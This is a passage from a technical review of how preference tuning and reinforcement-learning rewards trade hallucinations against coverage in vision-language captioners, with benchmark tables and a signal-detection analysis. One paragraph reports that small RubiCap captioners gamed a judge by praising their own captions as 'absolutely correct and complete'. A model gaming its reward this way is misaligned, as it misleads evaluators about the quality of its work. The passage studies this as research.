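Shorter captions could account for about four fifths of the improvement from EOS, but only about a third of the improvement from HA-DPO or HALVA. The real share may be higher, because errors are more common towards the end of a caption and cutting it off removes a disproportionate number of them. Length is a less likely explanation for HALVA's result on a different open model, VILA-1.5. Average length was almost unchanged, at 182.6 compared with 183.4, while the share of captions with an invented object fell from 33.0 to 30.0 per cent. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, however, HALVA lowered the share of mentioned objects that were invented only from 13.0 to 12.8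 per cent.

Coverage figures are available for more methods. The following table shows AMBER's two description scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after tuning. The baselines differ slightly because the results come from different papers, by Liu and colleagues (HA-DPO, RLAIF-V, OPA-DPO, OViP and HALVA), Kim and Yoon (LLaVA-RLHF, POVID and JoMPO) and Compagnoni and colleagues (CHAIR-DPO). None of these papers gives coverage or caption length for CSR or RLHF-V.

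| Method | False share of mentioned objects | Coverage of annotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 7.7 → 9.7 | 51.6 → 53.2 |
| HA-DPO | 7.1 → 5.6 | 50.0 → 49.4 |
| POVID | 7.7 → 7.4 | 51.6 → 51.3 |
| RLAIF-V | 7.1 → 3.1 | 50.0 → 49.8 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 7.6 → 3.0 | 51.7 → 46.6 |
| OPA-DPO | 7.1 → 2.4 | 50.0 → 45.2 |
| OViP | 7.1 → 4.0 | 50.0 → 51.1 |
| HALVA | 7.1 → 5.7 | 50.0 → 52.9 |
| JoMPO | 7.7 → 4.1 | 51.6 → 58.9 |

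The objection is largely right about OPA-DPO and CHAIR-DPO. For every 100 annotated objects, the untuned model in the OPA-DPO comparison mentions 50 and adds about 3.8 false ones. After tuning, it mentions 45.2 and adds about 1.1. Tuning therefore removed 4.8 real objects and 2.7 false ones, so nearly two thirds of the removed mentions were correct. The proportion for CHAIR-DPO is almost the same. These figures treat every mention as a different object. About 93 per cent of the original mentions were correct, so both methods did remove the less reliable ones, much as a stricter penalty for false claims would.

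In CHAIR-DPO, the parameter $\beta$ behaves like such a penalty. It controls how closely DPO keeps the model to its starting point, and Compagnoni and colleagues tried 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Going from no tuning to $\beta = 0.5$ removes about 2.3 false objects and 3.0 real ones per 100 annotated objects. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 removes only another 0.5 false objects, along with 2.1 more real ones. As the argument about thresholds predicts, more real objects are lost for each additional false one removed.

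RLAIF-V removes about 2.2 false objects and only 0.2 real ones. OViP and HALVA mention fewer false objects and more real ones, so on AMBER the objection doesn't apply to them. RLAIF-V does less well on Object HalBench, where its F1 score falls from 72.4 to 69.8 although far fewer of its descriptions contain an invented object. F1 could fall this way only if the descriptions left out more real objects.

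LLaVA-RLHF's captions include more of the annotated objects than LLaVA-1.5's, but also more objects that aren't in the image. Human raters may have rewarded detail along with accuracy. However, LLaVA-RLHF came out shortly before LLaVA-1.5, so the figures probably don't compare one model before and after tuning.

Liu and colleagues raise the objection themselves, arguing that leaving out an object amounts to treating it as absent, so omission is also a kind of hallucination. That stretches the usual meaning of the word, and an unmentioned lamp doesn't mislead a reader the way an invented one does, but their argument explains why they added coverage-based F1 scores to their evaluation. Compagnoni and colleagues acknowledge that CHAIR-DPO gives up coverage for fewer errors and defend the result as a good balance. They point to REVERSE, a competing method that produces even fewer captions with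 an invented object but covers only 26.9 per cent of the annotated objects.

Preference pairs may not be necessary for a good result on AMBER. Liu and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning baseline lowered the false share to 3.5 per cent with coverage of 50.6, about as good as OViP's results. But its question-answering score on LLaVA-W fell from 57.2 to 52.2, while OViP's rose to 63.1.

### Training on CHAIR and testing on CHAIR

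CHAIR-DPO selects its training pairs with the same metric it later uses to show improvement. The share of COCO captions with an invented object falls from 50.6 to 14.4 per cent at $\beta = 0.2$, but a model can also lower this figure by learning to avoid whatever CHAIR counts as an error. For example, if a response loses because CHAIR counts its "orange juice" as an orange, training discourages a good description.

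The labels also give almost no credit for detail. Given the short caption of the man with the phone and the long faulty one, the model would learn to prefer the short one. The short caption and the long accurate one would both score zero, so the filter would discard the pair. Detail helps only when both captions contain an error, because more correct objects then lower the share of false ones. Removing tied pairs lowered coverage from 48.4 to 46.6 at $\beta = 0.2$, while reducing the false share on AMBER from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent.

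The object detector introduces another bias. CHAIR normally relies on human annotations, but here any object mentioned in the caption counts as hallucinated if the detector misses it. Detectors miss small and partly hidden objects most often, so training probably discourages the model from mentioning these even when it identifies them correctly.

Results on AMBER and Object HalBench, which identify invented objects in other ways, suggest that much of the improvement is real. At $\beta = 0.2$, the share of captions with a false object falls from 35.0 to 14.7 per cent on AMBER and from 47.4 to 8.6 per cent on Object HalBench. But these benchmarks also count only objects, so they don't measure whether colours, counts or positions became more accurate.

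In one published example, LLaVA-1.5-7B before tuning describes a woman painting a green wall and invents two other people and a chair. The tuned model leaves them out and correctly adds that the woman is wearing glasses. It also shortens the caption from 86 words to 52 and no longer mentions that the wall is green. The CHAIR score reflects the removal of the invented people and chair, but not the added glasses or the omitted wall colour.

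### Newer models

JoMPO gives the largest gain in coverage on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but most of that gain probably comes from the data rather than the new loss. Kim and Yoon first fine-tuned the model on their dataset of GPT-4o responses, and then applied JoMPO. Plain DPO on the same dataset gives almost the same coverage (59.0, compared with 58.9 for JoMPO) but a somewhat higher false share (5.3 per cent, compared with 4.1), so the new loss does seem to help with accuracy.

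On Qwen2-VL-7B, a stronger model from 2024, JoMPO has the opposite effect on coverage.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| False share of mentioned objects | 7.7 → 4.1 | 6.8 → 4.3 |
| Captions with a false object | 34.7 → 20.8 | 54.5 → 23.5 |
| Coverage | 51.6 → 58.9 | 72.1 → 62.0 |

Before tuning, Qwen2-VL makes fewer errors per object than LLaVA-1.5, but more of its captions contain an error because it mentions more objects. Tuning removes about 2.5 false objects and 10 real ones from its captions per 100 annotated objects. An F1 score calculated from the false share and coverage falls from 81.3 to 75.2, although Kim and Yoon describe the results for Qwen2-VL as consistent improvements. The tuned versions of Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5-13B all cover about 60 per cent of the annotated objects. Perhaps all three learned the level of detail in the training responses, which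 was more than LLaVA-1.5 normally gives and less than Qwen2-VL does.

Kim and Yoon don't report average caption lengths, but they print three captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after tuning. The original captions have 100, 113 and 97 words, and the tuned ones have 62, 48 and 64. Three chosen examples are weak evidence, but if they are typical, the tuned LLaVA-1.5 covers more objects in far fewer words. Shorter captions therefore don't always contain less information.

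Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, show that preference pairs can easily teach brevity by accident. In their method, HalluVL-DPO, the model generates both the preferred and the rejected response, one of them with a hint added to the prompt. For example, the prompt might suggest that an absent object is present in order to get a hallucinated description. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185. Training the model only on these pairs shortened its captions by more than 70 per cent.

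The researchers found two ways to keep the lengths nearly equal. In one, the prompt for the preferred response contains a correct hint and the prompt for the rejected response contains a misleading one, which gives averages of 106 and 103 tokens. In the other, the model first writes a normal description. The researchers replace one sentence, usually a late one, with a statement that an absent object is present, and the model completes the description from there. The averages are 173 and 172 tokens. The final dataset combines questions about objects and their properties with equal parts of all three kinds of description pair, so some of the length bias probably remains.

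HalluVL-DPO reduces the share of COCO captions with an invented object from 53 to 12 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 37.8 to 23.4 per cent for Qwen2-VL-7B. But Khayatan and colleagues don't report coverage or the final models' caption lengths. They warn that a low hallucination score doesn't guarantee a complete description, and their results can't rule out that the tuned models say less.

### Caution and better use of the image

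HALVA is evidence that tuning can make a model use visual information more effectively, rather than simply making it more cautious. Sarkar and colleagues froze the vision encoder and the connector and trained only the language model, so the tuned model receives the same visual information as before. Yet it mentions more of the objects in AMBER's images and fewer false ones. At least some of the original errors and omissions were therefore not due to missing information in the encoder's output.

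HalluVL-DPO also trains only the language model, and it makes LLaVA-1.5-7B clearly more cautious. Khayatan and colleagues asked the model yes/no questions about objects that were present and about plausible objects that were absent. Accuracy rose from 58.5 to 76.5 per cent for absent objects but fell from 94.9 to 87.4 per cent for present ones, as the model more often denied that they were there. A version that gives more weight to pairs with a clear difference in meaning strengthened both effects, with accuracy of 81.3 per cent for absent objects and 84.3 per cent for present ones. The model still did better on the test overall.

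For Qwen2-VL-7B, by contrast, accuracy for present objects was 93.3 per cent before tuning and 93.4 after, and accuracy for plausible absent objects fell slightly, from 85.3 to 83.3 per cent. The model therefore didn't get better at recognizing objects when asked, but its captions included fewer nonexistent ones. This suggests that tuning changed which objects its captions mention, and that the model could already have avoided some of the false ones before tuning. Shorter captions would also lower CHAIR scores, so reporting caption lengths would make this evidence much stronger.

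## Reinforcement learning with separate scores for accuracy and coverage

A preference pair records only which of two captions is better, so a captioner trained on such pairs can learn to leave things out. Several methods from 2026 count false claims and omissions separately and use both counts in the reward. Each kind of error then has an explicit penalty, and researchers can adjust one penalty and see how both counts change.

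### How ClaimDiff-RL finds errors

*ClaimDiff-RL* starts from Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a much larger open model than the ones in most captioning experiments, after fine-tuning on captions by Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. The reinforcement learning stage uses 10,000 images. For each image, Gemini writes a reference caption and the captioner writes eight captions of its own. Gemini then acts as the judge and compares each of the eight with the reference:

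1. It lists concrete differences between the two captions, such as the colour of an awning or the number of chairs.
2. It checks each difference against the image and decides whether the captioner's version, the reference, both or neither is right.
3. It names the type of each error in its own words, for example a count mismatch or a text omission.
4. It gives each error a severity. Level 3 is for false statements, level 2 for missing or incomplete details, and level 1 for faults of style or tone.

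A program then turns the list into a reward. The reference only determines which details the judge checks, so the captioner isn't penalized for leaving out a dog that is in the reference but not in the image. But if both captions contain the same false claim, the list doesn't include it and the captioner isn't penalized. Shared errors are quite likely because the captioner learned from Gemini's captions and Gemini also wrote the references.

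### Two rewards from the same list of errors

Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E_A$ the total weight of the captioner's errors, $E_B$ the total weight of the reference's errors and $W_{\max}$ the largest severity weight. The relative reward compares the two captions:

$$R_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{clamp}\left(\frac{E_A - E_B}{W_{\max} D},\, -1,\, 1\right),$$

where the clamp keeps the fraction between −1 and 1. The actor-only reward ignores the reference's errors ("actor" is the paper's name for the captioner):

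$$R_{\mathrm{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{W_{\max} D}.$$

The default weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6 for the three levels of severity. Suppose the judge lists four differences for the photograph of the man with the cell phone. The captioner invented a television (1.6) and left out the glasses (1.25). The reference gave the phone the wrong colour (1.6) and left out the plant (1.25). The errors total 2.85 on each side, so the relative reward is 0.5. The actor-only reward is 1 − 2.85/6.4, or 0.55.

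Suppose the captioner also mentions a lamp that isn't in the reference. If the lamp is real, it becomes a fifth difference, and the judge should count it as an omission by the reference. The relative reward then rises to 0.58 and the actor-only reward to 0.64. If the lamp is invented, they fall to 0.40 and 0.44. Mentioning the lamp increases the expected value of either reward if the probability that the lamp is real exceeds a threshold slightly above 55 per cent.

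The two rewards diverge as the captions get better. The actor-only reward is effectively an average over the differences, with a true extra detail counting as 1 and a false one as 0. Adding a detail therefore raises the expected reward only if its probability of being true is higher than the caption's current reward. If that reward is already 0.9, the detail must be more than 90 per cent likely to be true. Under the relative reward, the threshold stays near 56 per cent as long as the caption is about as good as the reference. This fits the researchers' observation that the relative reward produced the longest captions and few omissions, while the actor-only reward steadily reduced hallucinations without a large increase in omissions.

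To penalize excessive hedging, a program counts phrases such as "possibly", "appears" and "red or orange", and lowers the reward if there are too many:

$$R \leftarrow R \cdot \exp\left(-0.1 \cdot \max(0,\, n_{\mathrm{amb}} - n_{\mathrm{free}})\right).$$

Here $n_{\mathrm{amb}}$ is the number of such phrases and $n_{\mathrm{free}}$ is the number allowed without penalty, one for every 90 words. A 250-word caption can contain two hedges without penalty. If it contains five, the three extra ones cut its reward by 26 per cent.

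With the relative reward, this penalty roughly halved hedging, from 1.75 to 0.89 phrases per 100 words. The captioner doesn't seem to have replaced hedges with false claims, since hallucinations fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.52 per image. Omissions rose from 0.76 to 0.80. Both changes are small enough to be noise. On a separate set of 3,000 images, the captioner's captions had 0.68 more errors per image than Gemini's, up from 0.52 without the penalty, so the penalty may have made them somewhat worse.

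### Whole-caption scores and omissions

The researchers compared these rewards with a simpler one, in which Gemini scores the whole caption from 0 to 10. In one version Gemini receives the reference caption, and in the other it receives only the image. The training images, starting model and settings were the same for all four rewards.

Both whole-caption rewards quickly reduced hallucinations. But the captions also became much shorter and left out more facts, especially when the judge had no reference. This happened even though the evaluation prompt asked for 200 to 300 words. The table shows F1 scores on Capability, a public benchmark that scores captions by category. The average covers all nine categories, including four not shown.

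| Reward | Objects | Number | Colour | Spatial relations | Camera angle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.2 | 44.1 | 71.0 | 57.9 | 63.8 | 69.5 |
| Whole caption, with reference | 79.8 | 37.0 | 70.7 | 57.2 | 66.3 | 67.9 |
| Whole caption, no reference | 74.8 | 31.1 | 67.8 | 55.6 | 67.3 | 65.8 |
| Relative | 82.8 | 49.8 | 71.7 | 64.2 | 67.0 | 71.5 |
| Actor-only | 79.5 | 45.6 | 72.1 | 59.0 | 65.5 | 69.3 |

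Without a reference, F1 fell most for object number, from 44.1 to 31.1. Counts are easy to get wrong, so leaving them out is a simple way to avoid errors. F1 for camera angle rose slightly, perhaps because describing the angle takes only one phrase, which fits even in a short caption.

Training on whole-caption scores raised the models' average on five visual question-answering benchmarks from 58.2 to 61.3 with a reference and 60.1 without one. Some of this gain may be recovery, because the earlier fine-tuning on captions had lowered the average by almost nine points. Still, the models answered visual questions better while describing less, so they had probably learned to leave out details they could have given, rather than become worse at using images.

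It's less clear that the single score was to blame. The ClaimDiff rewards are also single numbers by the time GRPO uses them. The prompt for whole-caption scoring told the judge to consider coverage and to penalize hallucination more than omission, but didn't specify how much more. A judge without a reference also detects fewer omissions. Omissions may therefore have been penalized too lightly under this prompt, and a whole-caption prompt that penalized them more might have done better.

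Whole-caption scores can also teach a model to praise its own captions instead of describing the image. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) trained small captioners with scores from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which rated each caption against a reference. The captioners with two and three billion parameters learned to praise themselves in this way, and one typical output called the description "absolutely correct and complete". In the worse of two training setups, CapArena's judge preferred the trained three-billion-parameter model's captions to the untrained model's only 7.8 per cent of the time. The reward made captions worse without making them more detailed or more cautious.

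### Raising the price of a false claim

*ClaimDiff-RL* tests the tradeoff more directly by varying its severity weights. It trains the captioner with the relative reward and three sets of weights, leaving out the hedging penalty, then counts errors on its 160 images with human captions.

| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | Price of a false claim relative to an omission | Hallucinations per image | Omissions per image |
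|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Hallucinations fell by 39 per cent from the first row to the last, while omissions almost doubled, and no setting improved both. The first increase in the hallucination penalty removed 0.58 hallucinations per image and added 0.27 omissions, or about 2.1 fewer hallucinations for each extra omission. The next increase removed 0.28 and added 0.16, a ratio of about 1.8. The reduction in hallucinations per extra omission therefore shrank slightly, as it did in CHAIR-DPO.

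Such small changes in the weights can matter because they change how likely a guess must be to be right before it raises the expected reward. Suppose the reference gives the colour of the phone. The penalty is the omission weight for leaving the colour out, the false-claim weight for a wrong colour, and zero for the right one. With equal weights, a wrong guess is penalised no more than an omission, so guessing always raises the expected reward. With the default weights, it does so if the probability of being right is above about 0.22, and with the strongest weights, above 0.25. (This ignores the effect on $D$.) For details the reference lacks, the thresholds with equal, default and strongest weights are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.57 if the two captions are otherwise about equally good.

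These thresholds change mostly between the first two settings, where hallucinations also fell most. The fall between the last two settings is larger than expected from the thresholds. This may partly be chance, since each setting has only one training run and one set of 160 images.

The researchers chose the middle setting as their default. On the 3,000 validation images, its captions averaged 0.52 more errors than Gemini's, compared with 0.92 more for equal weights and 0.86 more for the strongest weights.

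In all these runs, the researchers froze the vision encoder and trained only the connector and the language model. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview judged the captions in both training and evaluation, so the table may not show errors that Gemini tends to miss. The Capability scores are a useful outside check, and on them the relative model beats Gemini in object number (49.8 to 48.5), spatial relations (64.2 to 62.8) and scene recognition (81.1 to 80.3), so it did more than imitate Gemini.

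### BalCapRL's three rewards

BalCapRL has separate rewards for precision, coverage and language. Ye and colleagues (the Apple group, not the developers of FeedQuill) trained it on about 90,000 images with reference captions by GPT-5-mini. A judge model, normally GPT-4o-mini, splits each caption and its reference into minimal claims and calculates:

- precision, the share of the caption's claims that are both true and about something a person could point to in the image;
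- coverage, the share of the reference's claims that the caption states or clearly implies;
- language, the average of ratings for clarity, fluency and coherence.

Under the pointing rule, "a red door" and "on the left" can count as correct, but "adds depth" and "inviting the viewer" can't. Without this rule, precision rewards empty commentary, because nobody can show such a phrase is false. Ye and colleagues show two captions for a picture of three stone blocks. The model trained without the rule writes about balance, harmony and the beauty of nature, while the model trained with it describes each stone's shape, edges and cracks.

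The rule can discourage details that a reader may want, such as that a road is wet or that a woman is a bride, because these are inferences rather than objects to point at. Ye and colleagues train with the strict rule, which they acknowledge may undervalue reasonable inferences. For evaluation, they relax it to accept inferences with clear visible evidence.

Length affects the reward only through the language score. If $\rho$ is the caption's length divided by the reference's, the language reward is

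$$\tilde{R}_{\mathrm{ling}} = \begin{cases} R_{\mathrm{ling}} & \text{if } 0.5 \le \rho \le 2, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A caption outside this window loses its language reward but keeps the other two. Inside the window, matching the reference's length more closely earns no extra reward. Ye and colleagues wanted to avoid a penalty that would pull captions towards the reference's length early in training, before the model had tried alternatives.

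### Adding rewards before or after normalizing

GRPO normally adds several rewards and then normalizes the total within the group of captions. Ye and colleagues instead normalize each reward separately and then add the results, following an earlier method called GDPO. They prove that when the rewards are added first, a caption's advantage depends only on its total reward, so any two captions in a group with the same total get the same advantage.

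Suppose a captioner writes three captions of one image, and the reward gives equal weight to precision and coverage.

| Caption | Precision | Coverage | Total | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 | −0.71 | +0.49 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 | −0.71 | −1.17 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.70 | +1.41 | +0.68 |

Captions A and B have the same total, so GRPO discourages them equally, although A is more accurate and B more complete. Normalizing first separates them. The three captions differ by at most 0.10 in precision but by 0.50 in coverage. A's lead of 0.10 in precision is therefore large for this group, whereas B's lead of 0.10 in coverage is small. (BalCapRL also normalizes across the whole training batch afterwards, which the table leaves out.)

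Separate normalization thus changes how much each error counts from image to image, depending on how much the captions differ. This may not always be right. Someone who values precision and coverage equally should be indifferent between A and B. Normalization also gives full weight to a precision difference of only 0.01, which may be noise in the judge's verdicts.

Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B with separately normalized rewards raised its DCScore from 43.3 to 52.0. Adding the rewards before normalizing them instead lowered the score to 38.0 and made the captions shorter than the untrained model's. Ye and colleagues weighted the rewards equally in this comparison, so adding them first might have worked with better weights.

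### Length and accuracy move separately

Ye and colleagues also removed or replaced other parts of the method, again with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and equal weights. The lengths below are averages over CapArena's images.

| Training | DCScore | Caption length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 131 |
| Full method | 52.0 | 203 |
| No precision reward | 41.2 | 163 |
| No coverage reward | 51.8 | 152 |
| No language reward | 53.4 | 375 |
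| No pointing rule | 39.2 | 240 |
| No length rule | 39.0 | 81 |
| Linear length penalty instead of the window | 52.7 | 90 |

Longer captions don't reliably score higher or lower. The model without a length rule and the one with a linear penalty write captions of similar length (81 and 90), but their scores differ by almost 14 points. The model with the linear penalty scores about as well as the full method, though its captions are less than half as long.

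The best evidence that accuracy can change while length stays nearly the same comes from two runs, one without a precision reward and one without a coverage reward. Their captions average 163 and 152 in length, but the model without a precision reward scores 10.6 points lower on DCScore. DCScore combines precision and recall, so the gap could come from either. The lower-scoring model was rewarded for coverage but not accuracy, so it probably makes more false claims.

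A small precision reward produced most of the gain in DCScore. With the other two weights at 0.3, raising the precision weight from 0 to 0.1 increased DCScore from 41.2 to 50.8. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 all gave between 52.0 and 52.8. The higher weights could still have changed the balance between false claims and omissions, which can't be seen from DCScore because it combines the two.

In Ye and colleagues' results, the language reward seems to explain the fall in length to 81 at least as well as their own suggestion that the model said less to avoid errors. The length rule acts only on the language reward, so the model trained without that reward had no length rule either. With only the precision and coverage rewards, its captions grew to 375. Adding a language reward without the length rule brought them down to 81. When scoring clarity, the judge is told to mark captions down for unnecessary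 detail and overloaded sentences, which probably favours short captions.

An upper limit on length alone didn't prevent short captions. With a window from 0 to 3 times the reference's length, the average caption length was 80. Raising the minimum to half the reference's length increased the average to 313 and DCScore from 39.4 to 54.0. A coverage reward therefore didn't guarantee detailed captions when another reward favoured short ones.

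Longer captions were less readable. Without the language reward, the CapArena score was −51.0, compared with −12.0 for the full method and −34.0 for the untrained model. The full method scored −19.0 in another of the paper's tables, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

For its main results, BalCapRL uses a weight of 0.1 for precision and 0.3 each for coverage and language. With these weights, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reaches a DCScore of 50.8 with an average caption length of 175. CapRL-3B has a lower DCScore, 48.6, and its captions are more than twice as long, but it scores higher on CaptionQA (82.6 versus 75.0). BalCapRL also raises the DCScore of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 46.0 to 53.4 and that of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 23.0 to 36.6, slightly above FeedQuill's 34.5.

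The choice of training judge barely changed the 3B model's DCScore, which was 50.8 with GPT-4o-mini, 50.9 with GPT-5-mini and 50.8 with GPT-5.4. The 7B model's CapArena score improved with the stronger judges, from 28.5 to 35.3 and 41.7. DCScore's checker, GPT-4o, may miss some of the errors that only a stronger training judge would have discouraged.

### Whether other two-part rewards preserve coverage

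Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, combine a CapRL-style reward for completeness with a reward for correctness. Four vision-language models write the questions that a caption has to answer, to cover more of the image than one model would. For the correctness reward, a program splits the caption into at most five claims, and a vision-language model rates how well the image supports each one. The final reward is

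$$R = 0.05\,R_{\mathrm{comp}} + 0.95\,R_{\mathrm{corr}}.$$

They trained Qwen3-VL-2B with GRPO on 44,000 images, using both rewards together and each one alone. The table shows the percentage of questions the captions answered and the percentage of their claims that passed a check against the image, for two sets of images, ChartQA (charts) and OCRBench (mostly text).

| Reward | Questions answered, ChartQA | Questions answered, OCRBench | Correctness, ChartQA | Correctness, OCRBench |
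|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 50.2 | 64.5 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 47.9 | 65.8 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 55.3 | 66.7 | 83.1 |

The correctness reward alone improved accuracy on both sets but lowered coverage on OCRBench by almost ten points. A model can avoid misreading text by not quoting it. The two rewards together improved accuracy and coverage on both sets, and coverage was higher than with the completeness reward alone. On ChartQA, each reward alone slightly improved both qualities, so Tang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that a single reward always harms the quality it doesn't target.

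Across nine datasets, the share of questions answered rose from 50.1 to 52.8 per cent, while correctness rose only slightly, from 70.2 to 70.6 per cent. In the same evaluation, CapRL-3B answered more questions than its base model (51.1 per cent, compared with 45.8), but its correctness was lower (66.9 per cent, compared with 67.8). Tang and colleagues also report that with an unconstrained completeness reward, correctness dropped markedly late in training while the reward kept rising.

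A weight of only 0.05 on completeness need not produce very cautious captions, because GRPO responds to differences within a group. If most captions of an image have nearly the same correctness score, completeness can still decide which of them gets the higher reward. Tang and colleagues choose the low weight because hallucinations are sparse. They also add the two rewards before normalizing, which BalCapRL warns against, and still improve both measures. Normalizing the rewards separately and choosing suitable weights seem to be two ways to balance them.

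*RubiCap* uses a checklist for each image. Five vision-language models describe the image, and Gemini 2.5 Pro treats as accurate only details that at least three of them mention. It compares these details with a caption from the model in training and writes pass-or-fail criteria for what that caption missed or got wrong. For a picture of a decorated cake, for instance, the caption might have to mention the writing on it. If criterion $m$ has weight $w_m$ and $y_m$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the reward is

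$$G = \frac{\sum_m w_m y_m}{\sum_m w_m}.$$

Minor faults have a weight of 1, important gaps 2 and critical failures, including hallucinations, 3. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that has no access to the image, checks the criteria during training. A new caption loses no points for inventing an object that no criterion mentions. The checklist can penalize known errors, but otherwise it works more like a coverage reward.

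Even so, Huang and colleagues report fewer hallucinations. They had GPT-5.4 rank anonymous captions from their trained 7B model, its untrained version, 32B and 72B models, and the dataset's human annotators. The trained 7B model received the lowest penalty for hallucination and the highest score for accuracy, and matched the 72B model on completeness. The consensus requirement may help by steering the captioner towards details that several models could detect.

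RubiCap also fitted more useful detail into captions limited to 100 words. It improved the CaptionQA score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 12.0 per cent and that of the 3B model by 9.5 per cent. In tests by Ye and colleagues without a word limit, RubiCap raised CaptionQA by only 1.1 points for each model. DCScore rose from 46.0 to 50.5 for the 7B model but fell from 43.3 to 43.0 for the 3B model. RubiCap's benefit to the smaller model therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

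### Errors that remain when both kinds have a price

These experiments are good evidence that reward design causes much of the loss of coverage seen in accuracy training. Models left out facts when trained with whole-caption scores or with a correctness reward alone, but largely avoided this when the rewards also penalized omissions. The BalCapRL runs show that adding a single reward, even one unrelated to accuracy, can also drastically change caption length.

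However, changing the weights in the severity test reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other. Even with the strongest weights, captions had an average of 1.32 false claims and 0.92 omissions per image. Reducing both requires a captioner that is better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. Training seems to have achieved some of this, since the relative reward improved F1 for objects, counts and spatial relations on Capability.

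Captions printed by Ye and colleagues show errors that remain after BalCapRL training with both precision and coverage rewards. According to the human description, one photograph shows a carved pumpkin with one triangular eye and a wide, smiling mouth. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B describes the pumpkin as having a triangular nose, a small, round eye and no visible mouth. After training, its caption has the same nose and eye but doesn't mention a mouth.

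The other photograph shows a bird on a statue's head and a stone hand reaching towards it. The trained model mentions the hand, which the untrained model left out, so its coverage improved. However, it wrongly describes the hand as wearing gloves. A larger penalty for false claims might have prevented this error, or it might have made the model leave out the hand again.

Such errors are especially hard to remove if the checker has the same weaknesses as the captioner. Tang and colleagues use Qwen3-VL-2B to check claims while training a captioner that starts from the same model. The checker can catch a false claim that the captioner would have judged false if prompted about it directly. But if the captioner misreads a detail, the checker is likely to misread it too and reward the mistake.

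## Tests that separate embellishment from failure to see

A captioner that names more absent objects after training may have become more likely to name objects whether or not they are present, or worse at telling which ones are in the image. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint lights and sounds, provides a separate measure of each change.

### Sensitivity and criterion

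The calculation starts from a list of candidate objects for each image, some present and others absent but plausible. Let $H$ be the share of present candidates that the captions name, and $F$ the share of absent ones. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

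The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well a model's mentions distinguish present objects from absent ones. It is zero when the model names present and absent objects equally often. The criterion $c$ measures how much evidence the model needs before it names an object, so a model with a lower $c$ names objects more readily.

Suppose each image has ten present candidates and twenty absent ones.

| Captioner | Present objects named | Absent objects named | Sensitivity | Criterion | False share of mentions |
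|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 20% |
| Readier to name objects | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 31% |
| Worse at seeing | 70% | 18% | 1.44 | 0.20 | 34% |

Embellishment predicts the second row, and perception failure predicts the third. The false share of mentions rises by a similar amount in both, so CHAIR's per-object figure would hardly distinguish them. Coverage is more useful because it rises to 90 per cent with embellishment and falls to 70 per cent with perception failure.

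Under the theory's usual assumptions (normally distributed evidence with equal spread), and with twice as many absent candidates as present ones, the criterion that maximizes expected reward is $\ln(2\lambda)/d'$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a false claim. The change in criterion from 0.22 to −0.22 is then optimal if the penalty falls from about 0.80 to 0.31. The criterion isn't fully independent of sensitivity, though. At a penalty of 0.80, a model whose vision worsened, lowering its sensitivity to 1.44, should raise its criterion to 0.32.

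Real results can come close to a pure change in criterion. The table below applies the formulas to the yes/no answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after the preference tuning by Khayatan and colleagues.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to plausible absent objects | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 94.9% | 41.5% | 1.85 | −0.71 |
| After HalluVL-DPO | 87.4% | 23.5% | 1.87 | −0.21 |
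| After the weighted version | 84.3% | 18.7% | 1.90 | −0.06 |

The model's greater caution came with hardly any improvement in telling present objects from absent ones.

Calculating sensitivity and criterion for captions also requires the number of absent objects that the model could have mentioned, which most benchmarks don't report. If we assume one such object for each object that AMBER annotates, then on Kim and Yoon's figures, JoMPO and the fine-tuning before it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's sensitivity from 1.76 to 2.18 and left its criterion almost unchanged (0.84 and 0.87). Qwen2-VL-7B's sensitivity stayed at about 2.2, while its criterion rose from 0.52 to 0.80. Assuming ten times as many absent objects changes the values but not the pattern. The training apparently made LLaVA better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones, and made Qwen2-VL more cautious about mentioning objects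 at all.

Sensitivity in captions still depends on more than vision. A captioner may recognize a doorknob but omit it as unimportant, which lowers $H$ just as failing to see it would. Separating these cases requires evidence from outside the caption.

### Image-like and language-like errors

Rohrbach and colleagues made an early attempt to find out where invented objects come from. They trained a classifier on the captioner's visual features and defined an object's image consistency as the probability the classifier gives it. They also trained a language model to predict each word from the preceding words, and defined language consistency as one divided by the word's rank among the model's predictions. The invented fork beside the broccoli ranked first, so its language consistency is 1.

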